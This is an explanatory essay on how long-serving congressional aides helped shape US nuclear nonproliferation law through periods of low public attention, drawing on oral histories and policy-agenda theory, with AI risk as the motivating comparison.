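# Long-serving congressional staff in nuclear arms control and climate policy, and what their record suggests for AI risk

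## How congressional staff work, and what happens when attention to a risk falls

In the United States Congress, staff draft bills and amendments, prepare hearings, brief legislators before votes, negotiate wording with other offices and answer letters from voters. They are unelected, and few people outside Washington know their names. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for legislators, noted that by most accounts Congress does not function without staff, but that there is "little systematic attention to what staff do".

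Most aides leave after a few years. A small number stay for ten, twenty or thirty, and some of them have spent much of that time on a single danger, such as nuclear weapons or climate change. Both dangers dropped out of the news for years at a time, yet Congress passed laws on both that long-serving aides had helped write. That record interests people who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since public concern about AI could also fade before Congress has acted. *Congressional staffing*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people with such worries, opens with Senator Edward Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 percent of the detailed drafting and negotiating of bills. The figure was Kennedy's impression, and it doesn't measure how much of the outcome aides decide.

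### Who hires staff, and who dismisses them

Senators and representatives hire their own personal staff and can dismiss them. Some aides work in the home state or district and help constituents with problems, while those in Washington mostly handle policy. *Taking the Lead* (Hagedorn, 2015), a doctoral dissertation by a former Senate aide, describes how broad a policy aide's duties can be. A House member may employ 18 full-time aides, and one of them may have to cover agriculture, energy and the environment. Senate offices are larger, so their aides can learn a subject in more depth.

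Committees divide the work of Congress by subject, such as armed services, foreign relations or energy, and examine bills before the full House or Senate votes on them. Committee staff usually specialise. The majority party in the chamber supplies the committee's chair, and the minority's senior member is called the ranking member. Each side has its own aides. Under the U.S. Code (2016), a committee can dismiss by majority vote the clerical aides it appointed by majority vote. Clerical aides appointed at the minority's request lose their posts when most of the minority members ask for it. In practice, the chair and the ranking member decide who holds the senior policy jobs.

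Committee aides tend to have the deepest knowledge of a subject. Hagedorn cites Whiteman's research from the 1980s, which drew on more than 300 interviews with aides who handled health care. Whiteman found that committee aides were the experts and that personal staff had more general knowledge. He expected to meet aides with a background in health care but did not; personal aides had chosen the subject or been assigned it by their office. If that holds for other fields, much of what a congressional specialist knows comes from years in the job.

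A committee post also puts an aide close to the bills that pass. *What Role Do Interest Groups Play in House Committees* cites figures from Adler and Wilkerson (2008) showing that bills a committee reports, or sends on to the full chamber, have about an 80 percent chance of passing there, compared with 7 percent for bills in general. Part of that gap must come from selection, since committees have little reason to report a bill that is sure to fail.

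None of these jobs is secure. Strand, Johnson and colleagues (2023) warned in *Surviving Inside Congress*, a handbook for new aides, that a member's entire staff lose their jobs when the member loses an election, though many find another member to work for. A retirement has the same effect. On a committee, aides loyal to one member usually leave when that member does, and the outgoing majority's staff normally lose their posts when a chamber changes hands. According to Hagedorn, a few experts keep their posts because both parties share them or because they transfer to whichever side holds the majority. An aide who stays with one subject for twenty years has therefore needed either a sponsor with a safe seat (a legislator who employs the aide and publicly supports and votes for the work) or a reputation good enough to get hired by another sponsor.

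Such careers are rare. When Fox and Hammond surveyed Congress in the 1970s, legislative aides had spent a little over two years in their jobs on average, and none had worked for the same member for more than six. Hagedorn suspected that careers had lengthened since then. But the House now has fewer positions for specialists. After Republicans won control in 1994, Speaker Newt Gingrich cut committee staff by a third. Petersen (2021), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels*, counted 8,831 House staff in 1977 and 9,034 in 2021, but jobs had shifted from committees to members' personal offices.

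### Authorizations, appropriations and must-pass bills

An authorization law creates or continues a programme, sets its rules and often caps its funding, but it does not normally supply the money. An appropriation gives an agency legal authority to spend a given sum, usually for one year. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, so an aide can win an authorization for a programme and still get no money to run it.

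A must-pass bill is one that nearly every legislator expects Congress to enact, such as the annual defense authorization or the appropriations that keep the government open. Because party leaders will find time for it, sponsors try to attach measures that would never get a vote alone. Laws with an expiry date offer a similar chance. Hagedorn's examples are the farm and highway bills, both due for renewal about every five years, and the Federal Aviation Administration law, which Congress extended nineteen times before passing a full renewal. Aides can therefore know years ahead roughly when a suitable bill will come up, but not whether anyone will care about their subject when it does.

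### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why people stop caring comes from the economist Anthony Downs, in a 1972 article on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology". Downs argued that public attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages, nearly always in the same order:

1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups already worry about it, but the public does not. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse at this point than when the public later took notice.
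2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events bring the problem to public notice, and people feel sure that society can solve it soon.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money or would hurt groups that benefit from things as they are.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people lose heart, some feel threatened by the remedy and others get bored, while a newer issue is entering its own second stage.
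5. The post-problem stage. The issue drifts into a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Simonpoli (2023), a politics student writing for a London School of Economics blog, gave the murder of George Floyd as a more recent example of alarmed discovery and pointed out that an issue has to stay dramatic to hold its audience. This is hard for slow dangers. An attention trough is a period when news coverage, public concern and hearings are all well below an earlier peak. It corresponds to Downs's last two stages.

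Downs argued that the cycle applies best to problems that most people do not suffer from day to day, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that have no lasting excitement of their own. Climate change fits that description fairly well. Nuclear war fits it less well, because it threatens everyone at once and is not dull; attention to it has depended more on crises between governments than on public boredom. Downs also recognised that a burst of attention can create agencies and programmes that keep working after the public loses interest. Critics have since argued that the article gave these too little weight. These agencies and programmes matter a good deal to congressional staff, because a programme still needs money every year after the publicity fades, and someone on a committee has to follow it.

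### Kingdon's policy windows

Downs explained the fall in attention but said less about how laws pass. Most political scientists turn to John Kingdon for that. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or new figures. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. In the political stream, elections and the national mood change what politicians are willing to do.

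Now and then the three come together and a policy window opens. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law, and others follow a shock. They close quickly because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, the event passes, a key person leaves, or nobody has a workable proposal ready. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 opened such a window for the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

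A policy entrepreneur, in Kingdon's term, is a person who puts time and reputation into promoting a proposal in the hope that Congress or an agency will adopt it. Entrepreneurs do much of their work before a policy window opens, which Kingdon called softening up. They give speeches, circulate papers, hold hearings and have bills introduced that have no chance of passing that year, so that influential people get used to the idea and its proponents find out what is wrong with it. A proposal survives if specialists think it can work in practice, if it fits their values and if they expect it to be affordable and acceptable to the public. Kingdon put special weight on persistence among the qualities of successful entrepreneurs, which is one reason to think that length of service might matter.

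Kingdon's interviews suggest a more modest role for staff than Kennedy's 95 percent. Kingdon recorded how often people discussed each group of participants as important. According to SuperSummary, which publishes a study guide to the book, the administration (the president, presidential staff and political appointees) came first, at 94 percent of interviews. Congress ranked nearly as high, and the media reached only 26 percent. Kingdon placed congressional staff, along with academics and career officials, in a "hidden cluster" that has more influence over which solutions are considered than over which problems the government takes up. The president and prominent legislators have more influence over the choice of problems. On this account, an aide who has a good bill ready still has no way to make Congress want one.

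Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), which reviews the research that followed Kingdon, counts a policy as successful once the government has formally adopted it. That is too early to judge nuclear and climate policy, because a later Congress can cut a programme's funding or repeal it.

### How to tell that attention has fallen

Researchers usually measure attention by counting news stories or congressional hearings, or by polling. Each method has a weakness. News counts jump after single events. Poll results depend heavily on the question. Gallup, for example, has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Most people name only one or two, so a recession will push every other subject down even if nobody's view of those subjects has changed.

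Public concern about the environment probably fell in a similar way after 2008. Drutman (2011), in *The Environment*, reported a poll in which the environment ranked last of 15 issues for Congress and the president to deal with that year. In a forced choice, 54 percent put the economy ahead of the environment and 36 percent did the reverse, whereas before 2008 the public had never put the economy first. Concern was clearly at a low point, but 24 percent of Americans still called the environment extremely important, the highest rating available.

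Hearings can follow a different pattern again, because they depend on who holds the chair. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* matched Gallup's question with records of what the American government did on the same subjects. The researchers expected public priorities to show up more clearly where there is little institutional friction, meaning few obstacles to acting. A chair can call a hearing with little trouble, while a law needs both chambers and, as a rule, the president's signature. The number of hearings may therefore rise with public concern while the number of laws stays flat. Hearings are also harder to interpret in a study of staff, because aides organise them. A run of hearings in a quiet decade may reflect the persistence of two or three people rather than wider interest in Congress.

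### What staff can do in a trough

Aides keep some influence when attention to a risk falls, and may even have more room to act. Hagedorn cites Manley's 1968 study of the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which found that aides had more influence over complex matters and less over matters that large numbers of people cared about. When few people are paying attention, a specialist can settle a good deal of technical detail but cannot easily get time on the floor of either chamber.

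When attention to a risk falls, the work congressional staff can do is mostly maintenance. An aide can update the agency names and cost estimates in a bill that failed six years ago, answer the objections that defeated it, and have the sponsor reintroduce it. Majority committee aides can persuade the chair to hold a hearing, which puts testimony on the public record and has officials answer questions while their superiors watch. Minority aides can suggest witnesses but seldom choose the topic.

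Staff can also use reporting requirements. A clause in a larger bill can require an agency to tell Congress by a fixed date, for example, how many warheads are in storage or what an emissions limit would cost. Few legislators will oppose such a clause. It makes an official responsible for the subject and gives aides figures they can use later. However, some reports arrive late, and a report has no effect if no one on the committee reads it.

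Scientists, former officials and agency staff can tell an aide what is technically possible, if the aide still knows whom to call. Contacts in the other party help when a bill needs votes from both sides. Strand and colleagues explained that friendships across party lines let aides work on compromises without exposing their employers to public attack, and called such friendships a dying tradition.

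### Did the aide make the difference?

An aide may do all of this for twenty years and see a law pass, yet have had little to do with it. Three questions help to judge whether an aide contributed. The first is whether the proposal existed before the policy window opened, which old bills, committee reports and hearing transcripts can usually settle. The second is whether the same people worked on it from the years of low attention until the vote. Employment records help to answer this, though they don't show who wrote a given clause. The third is whether the proposal would probably have passed without those people.

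The last question is by far the hardest. If a president wanted the measure, several offices had similar drafts, and the final vote was lopsided, one aide's absence would probably have changed the details at most. If the sponsor had dropped the subject and a particular aide talked them back into it, the case that the aide mattered is stronger. Scholars disagree about how often the second situation arises. Price (1971) found some committee aides who acted as entrepreneurs and looked for policies to change. DeGregorio (1988) found aides who advocated only what their employers would have thought of themselves. Statistical studies of staff and the passage of bills can help show the general pattern, but they cannot establish whether an aide changed the outcome in a particular case.

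Much of the evidence on single cases comes from memoirs and interviews, often given many years later by people who were proud of their work. The official record does little to correct these accounts because it names a bill's sponsor, not the aides who worked on it. Its few mentions of aides are usually favorable, since members thank them in floor speeches when a large bill passes or a valued aide leaves. Academic work has a milder form of the same problem. Hagedorn studied five congressional offices from the inside, many of them run by friends and former colleagues.

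The choice of cases also biases the evidence toward successes. Historians write about the proposal that was prepared when Congress was ready to act, and hardly anyone interviews the aide who kept a bill up to date for fifteen years without seeing it come to a vote. The climate bills of 2010 are valuable cases because they failed in the Senate despite having drafts, experienced staff and committed sponsors.

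## 1972 to 1999: nuclear specialists on Senate staffs

Leonard Weiss, a mathematician, joined the office of Senator John Glenn of Ohio on a one-year fellowship in January 1976 and stayed until Glenn retired in January 1999. For most of that time he worked on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that do not have them. Much of the evidence comes from the Senate Historical Office's *Leonard Weiss Oral History Interviews*, six conversations with a Senate historian in 2004 and 2005. Weiss got some dates wrong, but he was frank about his defeats. Parts of his story can be checked against the statute, the voting record and accounts from two other former Glenn aides.

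### India's test and Paul Leventhal's plan

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded one before, and India had taken its material from a programme it had presented as civilian. Interest in proliferation rose sharply in Congress, so the laws that followed came from a period of high attention.

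Civilian nuclear power overlaps with bomb-making at two points. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A country that buys either kind of plant for peaceful purposes has done much of the work toward a weapon.

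Until 1977, nuclear bills went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had equal numbers of senators and representatives. Normally the two chambers pass different versions of a bill and negotiate the differences in a conference. The Joint Committee reported the same bill to both, so outsiders had little chance to change it. The committee's members were also friendly to the nuclear industry.

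Paul Leventhal came to the Senate in 1969 as press secretary to Senator Jacob Javits and was special counsel to the Government Operations Committee from 1972 to 1976, according to Kemp's *Nuclear Control Institute Founder Leventhal Dies*. *Nuclear Proliferation*, a memoir chapter by a physicist who advised Glenn on science from 1975 to 1977, credits Leventhal with the original ideas for the export legislation. He had already worked on the law that divided the old Atomic Energy Commission into a development agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His committee had no right to amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but it had authority over how the government was organised, so Leventhal proposed to treat proliferation as a problem of organisation.

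The committee's chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, let Glenn, a first-year senator, run the hearings, which opened in January 1976 over the Joint Committee's protests. The physicist had been given the subject only because Glenn's usual aide for it had broken a shoulder. He recruited the witnesses, starting with a call to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal asked Congress and the president to stop all American nuclear exports at once. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

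Leventhal left the committee in 1976, before the export law passed. He was back in the Senate from 1979 to 1981 as staff director of its nuclear regulation subcommittee, then founded the Nuclear Control Institute and was its president for 22 years. He spent most of his years on the subject outside Congress.

### A fellow who stayed

Weiss was a full professor at the University of Maryland who studied the equations that describe control systems. He knew little about Congress. Dan Dreyfus, a senior Senate aide, warned him that many offices would see a fellow as someone who needed months of help and then left. Weiss was also well to Glenn's left. Activist friends told him this was an advantage, because a senator who already agreed with him would vote the same way without his help.

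Proliferation was one of several subjects he took up that year. Senator Stuart Symington's 1976 amendment cut off American economic and military aid to countries that imported or exported enrichment or reprocessing equipment. Javits wanted an exception for countries that accepted safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Weiss thought the safeguards of the time were too weak for reprocessing. He pushed for a separate Glenn amendment, which cut off aid over trade in reprocessing equipment whether or not the buyer accepted safeguards.

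In 1977 Ribicoff created a subcommittee on energy, nuclear proliferation and federal services for Glenn, who made Weiss its staff director. No other committee was doing much on proliferation. "There was a vacuum existing and we filled it," Weiss told the Senate Historical Office.

### How the 1978 law passed

An earlier nuclear export bill had stalled in 1976. White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library show Senator Charles Percy, a Republican, looking for a compromise while Senator Howard Baker kept a hold on the bill, meaning he would object if anyone brought it up. Weiss and Percy's aide Connie Evans replaced the old text with a new one. The bill's sponsors introduced it at the start of 1977 and held hearings by April. The new Carter administration produced its own bill, but Weiss spent that summer negotiating over the Senate text with the State Department, the Arms Control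 and Disarmament Agency, the energy department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Three committees had jurisdiction over the bill. Ribicoff's committee, by then called Governmental Affairs, approved it unanimously after Weiss explained the staff draft. Agreement was harder in Foreign Relations, where two aides to Senator Frank Church, Ira Nordlicht and Jerry Levinson, wanted plutonium to become an ordinary reactor fuel. Weiss and Nordlicht worked until five in the morning on one section of the committee's report and could not agree, so they filled it with quotations from senators on both sides. The Energy Committee handled only one section of the bill.

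Senator James McClure of Idaho, a strong supporter of nuclear power, then produced a long list of amendments. Weiss spent most of three weeks going through them with McClure's aide, Chuck Trabandt. They accepted some as written and others with changes. Weiss refused a few that would have gutted the bill. McClure still let the bill come to the floor because he expected to raise those amendments again in conference.

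The Senate passed the bill by 88 votes to 3 on February 7, 1978, according to *Key Vote 95th Congress, Senate, Vote 666* in Voteview's database of roll calls. Senators were more divided in the previous vote, which Voteview records as 56 to 36, on whether to set aside an amendment that would have let regulators fully review an export licence only once every five years.

McClure never got his conference. The House had already passed a milder bill, and the Senate's managers replaced its entire text with their own and sent it back. Weiss remembered this being done by unanimous consent in the good mood after the vote. The roll call shows that the 88 to 3 vote was on the House bill with the Senate's text already in it, so the swap was less hidden than he recalled. The harder step was in the House, where a leading defender of the industry could have blocked the bill by objecting. Weiss had heard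 that one of the House sponsors told this member that the new text was close to what the House had passed, "even though it wasn't". The member did not object, and the House agreed. In his *Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, Carter (1978) thanked the sponsors, their colleagues and their staffs.

### What the law required of buyers

Before 1978 the United States had no detailed legal criteria for nuclear exports. As Weiss summarised the new ones, a country that wanted American reactors, fuel or equipment had to meet four main conditions:

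1. It had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built without American help. Specialists call these full-scope safeguards.
2. It had to protect nuclear material adequately against theft and sabotage.
3. It had to give the United States a right of consent over spent fuel from American exports, so that it could not reprocess the fuel for plutonium if Washington objected.
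4. It could not explode a nuclear device. If it did, American nuclear supplies would stop.

The law also required every agency with a stake in an export application to review it. If the agencies disagreed, the case went to a new interagency group and, if the group couldn't resolve it, to the president's national security adviser.

Congress also included inducements in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. It told the president to seek an international fuel authority that would guarantee supplies, and asked for proposals for an interim stockpile with enough low-enriched uranium to produce 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, roughly what a hundred large reactors generate in a year. To qualify, a country without nuclear weapons would have to accept full safeguards, make no nuclear explosive, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and place any it already had under international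 supervision. Another part of the law, which Weiss wrote, offered developing countries help with non-nuclear energy sources.

Congress never properly funded the energy programme, and nobody set up the fuel authority. In 2004 Weiss noticed officials discussing a fuel guarantee as a way to stop Iran's enrichment programme. He was convinced that none of them knew the idea was already in American law.

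The law was also weak on existing nuclear agreements. It called on the president to renegotiate them so that the United States gained the right of consent, but nothing would happen if the talks failed. The European Atomic Energy Community, which handled nuclear trade for Western Europe, refused. Carter's negotiator, Gerard Smith, told Glenn that the task was impossible.

A few years later, Congress's auditors found in GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* that the law had had limited short-term effect abroad, but they described it as a long-term agenda and advised against major changes. A study based on interviews with people on both sides, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978: origins, contradictions, and implications*, attributed the worldwide controversy over the law partly to the United States having acted alone. European suppliers adopted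 full-scope safeguards as a condition of export only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. By Weiss's own account, this discovery, 13 years after the American law, convinced them.

Stanford University, where Weiss later became a visiting scholar, describes him as the law's chief architect. That seems fair as far as the text goes, but Congress would probably have passed some export law without him. India's test had created the demand, the new president opposed plutonium fuel, and the House had approved its own bill almost without opposition. Weiss thought a conference might have produced a law, though "a totally different bill". If so, the aides' contribution was to make the law stricter.

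### What an aide owed to his senator

Weiss could usually choose his own work, but he was not free to say everything he believed. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear test. Weiss believed that it was one, probably by Israel. The Carter administration did not want to say so, and when CBS News sent a camera crew to interview Weiss, the White House called Glenn, who ordered Weiss not to call the flash a test. Weiss said on air that he didn't know what had happened, and later explained that he had not wanted to lose his job.

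Weiss had limited success in changing Glenn's mind about nuclear power. Glenn managed the 1978 bill on the floor while worrying that it might slow the industry. Weiss had been telling him for years about waste, safety and proliferation, but he attributed the end of Glenn's enthusiasm to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

The law also damaged Weiss's prospects outside the Senate. Richard Kennedy, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned him over lunch during the negotiations that people in the industry were calling the legislation "the Len Weiss bill". In the 1990s Weiss sought a seat on that commission. An official in the Clinton White House told him that Entergy, an energy company, had asked around the industry and heard a good deal against him. He did not get the nomination. In a specialised field, the people an aide antagonises may also have a say in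 who gets the other jobs open to that aide.

### Richard Perle and the arms agreements of the 1970s

Other aides worked just as persistently against arms control. Richard Perle worked for Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, from 1969 to 1980. Jackson distrusted the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. When Congress considered the first SALT agreements in 1972, Perle helped Jackson with an amendment, which Congress adopted, urging that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels of these weapons than the Soviet Union. Critics of later negotiations could judge each draft by that standard.

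Perle and Jackson then fought the second SALT treaty, which Carter signed in 1979. The Senate never voted on it, but their influence on that outcome is hard to judge because Carter himself asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Perle's task was also easier than Weiss's in one respect, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting and its opponents can therefore win with just over a third.

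Both men learned a technical subject thoroughly, served a committed sponsor for more than a decade and knew how to put a condition into a bill, but they had different aims. Trabandt, Nordlicht and Levinson also knew nuclear policy well and, on a smaller scale, used that knowledge to loosen the 1978 bill. Long service made all these aides more effective without making the Senate as a whole more favourable to arms control.

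After the 1980 election, Perle became an assistant secretary of defense under President Ronald Reagan. He was with Reagan at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Weiss thought Reagan was sincere and that the conversation had badly frightened Perle. By then, Weiss had worked for the Senate minority for nearly six years.

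### In the minority, 1981 to 1986

When Republicans won the Senate in 1980, Weiss had to let some of his staff go, though he found other jobs for nearly all of them. His office moved to a former apartment building whose floors were too weak to hold a four-drawer filing cabinet. At one point, only one colleague helped him with the subcommittee's policy work, which happened to include the Postal Service because of committee politics.

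Many Americans were alarmed about nuclear war in those years, but they worried mostly about the American and Soviet arsenals and gave much less attention to the spread of weapons to other countries. Weiss could no longer decide what hearings to hold, and most of the bills he drafted for Glenn were meant to make a point and made no progress. He turned to letters, speeches and investigations.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was especially useful. Weiss had it examine security at the national weapons laboratories. He knew its staff well enough to ask for particular people by name, and sometimes persuaded them to change a draft report. Warren Donnelly, a senior analyst at the Congressional Research Service, supplied Glenn with reports on nuclear matters for many years. Such help allowed a very small office to keep producing new information.

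Richard Kennedy, by then Reagan's ambassador for nonproliferation, wanted a nuclear cooperation agreement with Beijing and told Glenn that China had given assurances that it no longer helped other countries get the bomb. Friendly officials in the State Department told Weiss that the assurances came from a toast a Chinese leader had made at a party. Glenn's office pressed for something in writing, and the administration eventually got a statement that repeated the toast. Weiss believed that this pressure, together with intelligence reports of Chinese nuclear exports, helped delay cooperation for years.

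He also kept criticising the IAEA for putting too much effort into promoting nuclear technology and too little into inspection. Its director, Hans Blix, visited Glenn at least twice a year. The criticism changed little at the time, but it later proved right in Iraq, where the agency's inspectors had reported that all was well while the government ran a secret weapons programme.

Reagan's appointees wanted to relax Carter's export policy, but Weiss got unexpected help from career officials at the State Department, who were slow to carry out the changes. Their slowness had exasperated him under Carter. The 1978 law also limited the appointees, who could not remove its conditions without going back to Congress.

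### Pakistan and the waivers

Pakistan was the hardest test of the laws Weiss had worked on. By 1979 the United States had cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment because of its nuclear programme. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter and then Reagan wanted to restore the aid.

Weiss thought a Pakistani bomb would do more harm than a Soviet success in Afghanistan, but most of Congress disagreed. The Reagan administration asked for a permanent waiver of the Symington and Glenn amendments. Glenn objected, and Congress granted a six-year waiver instead, with a clause that would end aid if Pakistan exploded a nuclear device. Glenn then voted for the waiver, a decision Weiss described as very difficult.

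Congress still had to approve the money every year, and each time Glenn went to the Senate floor with new evidence about the weapons programme, argued against the funding and lost. The United States sent roughly $5 billion in military aid. Weiss noted that Pakistan deployed the arms near its border with India, not near Afghanistan, although their stated purpose was to deter a Soviet attack.

Meanwhile, Pakistani agents were buying equipment in the United States for the weapons programme, and some were caught. Congress responded in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler. Weiss, whose senator was no longer on the Foreign Relations Committee, said he wrote one of its two clauses. The amendment stopped aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. This was stricter than the clause in the waiver because Pakistan could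 now lose its aid without testing a device.

Reagan and then George H. W. Bush continued to certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. According to Weiss, officials knew by 1988 at the latest that Pakistan had the bomb, but argued that there was no proof it had assembled one. Weiss replied that by this reasoning the United States had no nuclear weapons until the late 1950s, because it used to store the components separately. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. In 1990 Bush did not make the certification, and aid to Pakistan stopped.

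The Pressler amendment took effect only once the president had no strong reason to avoid it, and by then Pakistan had a nuclear weapon. Weiss had used his expertise to help write the penalty and supply the evidence, but neither he nor Glenn could get two presidents and a majority of Congress to put preventing proliferation ahead of the war.

### Randy Rydell and the law of 1994

Democrats regained the Senate in the 1986 election. Glenn became chairman of the full Governmental Affairs Committee, and Weiss became its staff director, a post he held until 1994. Weiss now had plenty of staff and money, but he also had to manage budgets and cover many other subjects, from civil service rules to financial controls, so he needed another specialist for proliferation.

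He chose Randy Rydell, a political scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main American weapons design laboratories. In the Ohio Public Policy Archives' oral history *Randy Rydell* (2025), Rydell said that he had applied to Glenn in 1979, just after finishing a doctorate on breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. He was rejected, and still had the letter. He had met Weiss while writing the dissertation and stayed in touch with him, and Weiss telephoned when a job came up. Rydell started in January 1987. His account is a second source on the later years, though hardly an independent one, since he admired both men and shared their views.

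His first big fight was over Japan. The administration had negotiated a new agreement that gave Japan consent for 30 years to reprocess American-supplied fuel, instead of deciding case by case. Glenn thought this made the right of consent in the 1978 law meaningless. Weiss expected several days to prepare for the Senate debate, then learned one morning that it would start within the hour. He wrote Glenn's speech by hand on the floor while Senator Dan Evans, who supported the agreement, read a long technical statement written for him by an industry lobbyist who had once served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Glenn's side lost by about 52 to 30. Weiss was sure they would have won with three more days, but on those figures Glenn would have lost even if every absent senator had voted with him.

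The committee did better with a bill to strengthen penalties. Rydell had found that American sanctions for spreading nuclear weapons were often weaker than those for chemical and biological weapons. He also found that American law had never defined a nuclear weapon, though the country had opposed their spread for more than four decades. Livermore had a working definition from years before, under which a device was a nuclear explosive if its nuclear yield was greater than that of one pound of TNT. Rydell put this into the bill. Officials told him everybody knew what a nuclear weapon was. He suspected some of them wanted to leave room for very small tests under a future test ban.

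Rydell worked on the bill for about five years. By his count, the Senate passed it three times without a dissenting vote, but it got stuck in disputes with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which at one stage wanted to put it into a trade bill as the committee's own. It became law as the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994.

This is stronger evidence for the value of persistence than the 1978 law is. There was no single shock comparable to India's test, although Iraq's secret programme had recently drawn Congress's attention to the problem. The same aide kept working on the text through repeated failures, and the definition of a nuclear explosive came from his own research. But the bill passed the Senate unanimously, so it faced little opposition there, and another office might eventually have written something similar.

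### The tests of 1998

In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The 1994 law had failed to deter either country. Rydell told the Ohio Public Policy Archives that Congress "folded" and, he thought, passed no more than a nonbinding resolution. He was too harsh about the first weeks, when President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions the law required. But Congress soon exempted food exports, which mattered to American farmers, and by October it had given the president power to waive many of the other sanctions.

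Rydell doubted that firm sanctions would have reversed anything, since both countries already had the weapons, but he was troubled by how quickly Congress had again put other concerns first. He eventually thought that export controls and sanctions could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone, and that governments could hardly call these weapons the ultimate guarantee of their security while telling others not to get them.

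By then Rydell was preparing to leave. Glenn had decided not to run again, and Rydell assumed that Senator Joseph Lieberman, who was in line to become the committee's senior Democrat, had less interest in the subject and would want his own staff. Rydell wrote to a diplomat he had met at a treaty conference and got an 11-month contract at the United Nations, where he stayed for 16 years. Weiss retired from the Senate staff in 1999.

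## 1991 to 1993: how the Nunn-Lugar amendment was written and passed

Senate aides drafted the Nunn-Lugar amendment, a law on Soviet nuclear weapons, in about a week, while two other aides, Leonard Weiss and Randy Rydell, were spending years on a sanctions bill. The Senate adopted the amendment by 86 votes to 8 on November 25, 1991, twelve days after a broader version had collapsed. It allowed the Pentagon to spend part of its budget on securing and destroying the weapons of its main adversary. This began cooperative threat reduction, in which the United States gives other countries money and technical help to guard or dismantle weapons of mass destruction.

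Such a policy takes more than a week to work out from nothing, and specialists had done much of the thinking beforehand. But most of them worked outside Congress, and at least one of the aides who wrote the text had learned the subject as a diplomat.

### The coup and the failure of Nunn-Aspin

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards, a participant at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest invited Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and was attending the conference, to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, collected the main accounts of what followed to judge how much private foundations had contributed. By Nunn's own account, he left Moscow convinced that the United States had to help Soviet leaders keep central control of their nuclear weapons,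 materials and expertise.

The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, most of them in Russia and the rest largely in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), an official history of the programme, describes one Soviet rocket army in Ukraine and Belarus that had more than 1,300 warheads, more than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined. Tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, were a more immediate worry because they were easier to move, more widely scattered and less firmly under central command.

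On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy most of its tactical nuclear weapons, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev agreed, which left the Soviet weapons ministry with thousands of warheads to dismantle and nowhere to store them. *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, by Paine and Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, describes a visit to Washington that October by Victor Mikhailov, the deputy minister in charge of weapons production. He came for talks that the council, an environmental group, had helped arrange. He and his colleagues also toured congressional offices, asking for $200 million for warhead storage and $500 million for a plant to store plutonium parts. Ministry officials said that withdrawing and dismantling the tactical weapons could take nine years without foreign help.

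Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, had proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid a week after the coup. Nunn had his own plan to help convert Soviet arms factories to civilian work. The two chambers' committees were already in conference over the annual defense authorization, so Nunn and Aspin merged their plans and tried to add the result to that bill. Their proposal gave the president discretion to spend up to $1 billion of the defense budget on several purposes:

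- food and medical aid;
- the transport, storage and dismantling of nuclear and chemical weapons;
- the conversion of arms factories;
- the cleanup of military sites;
- training and housing for officers who were leaving the Soviet missile forces.

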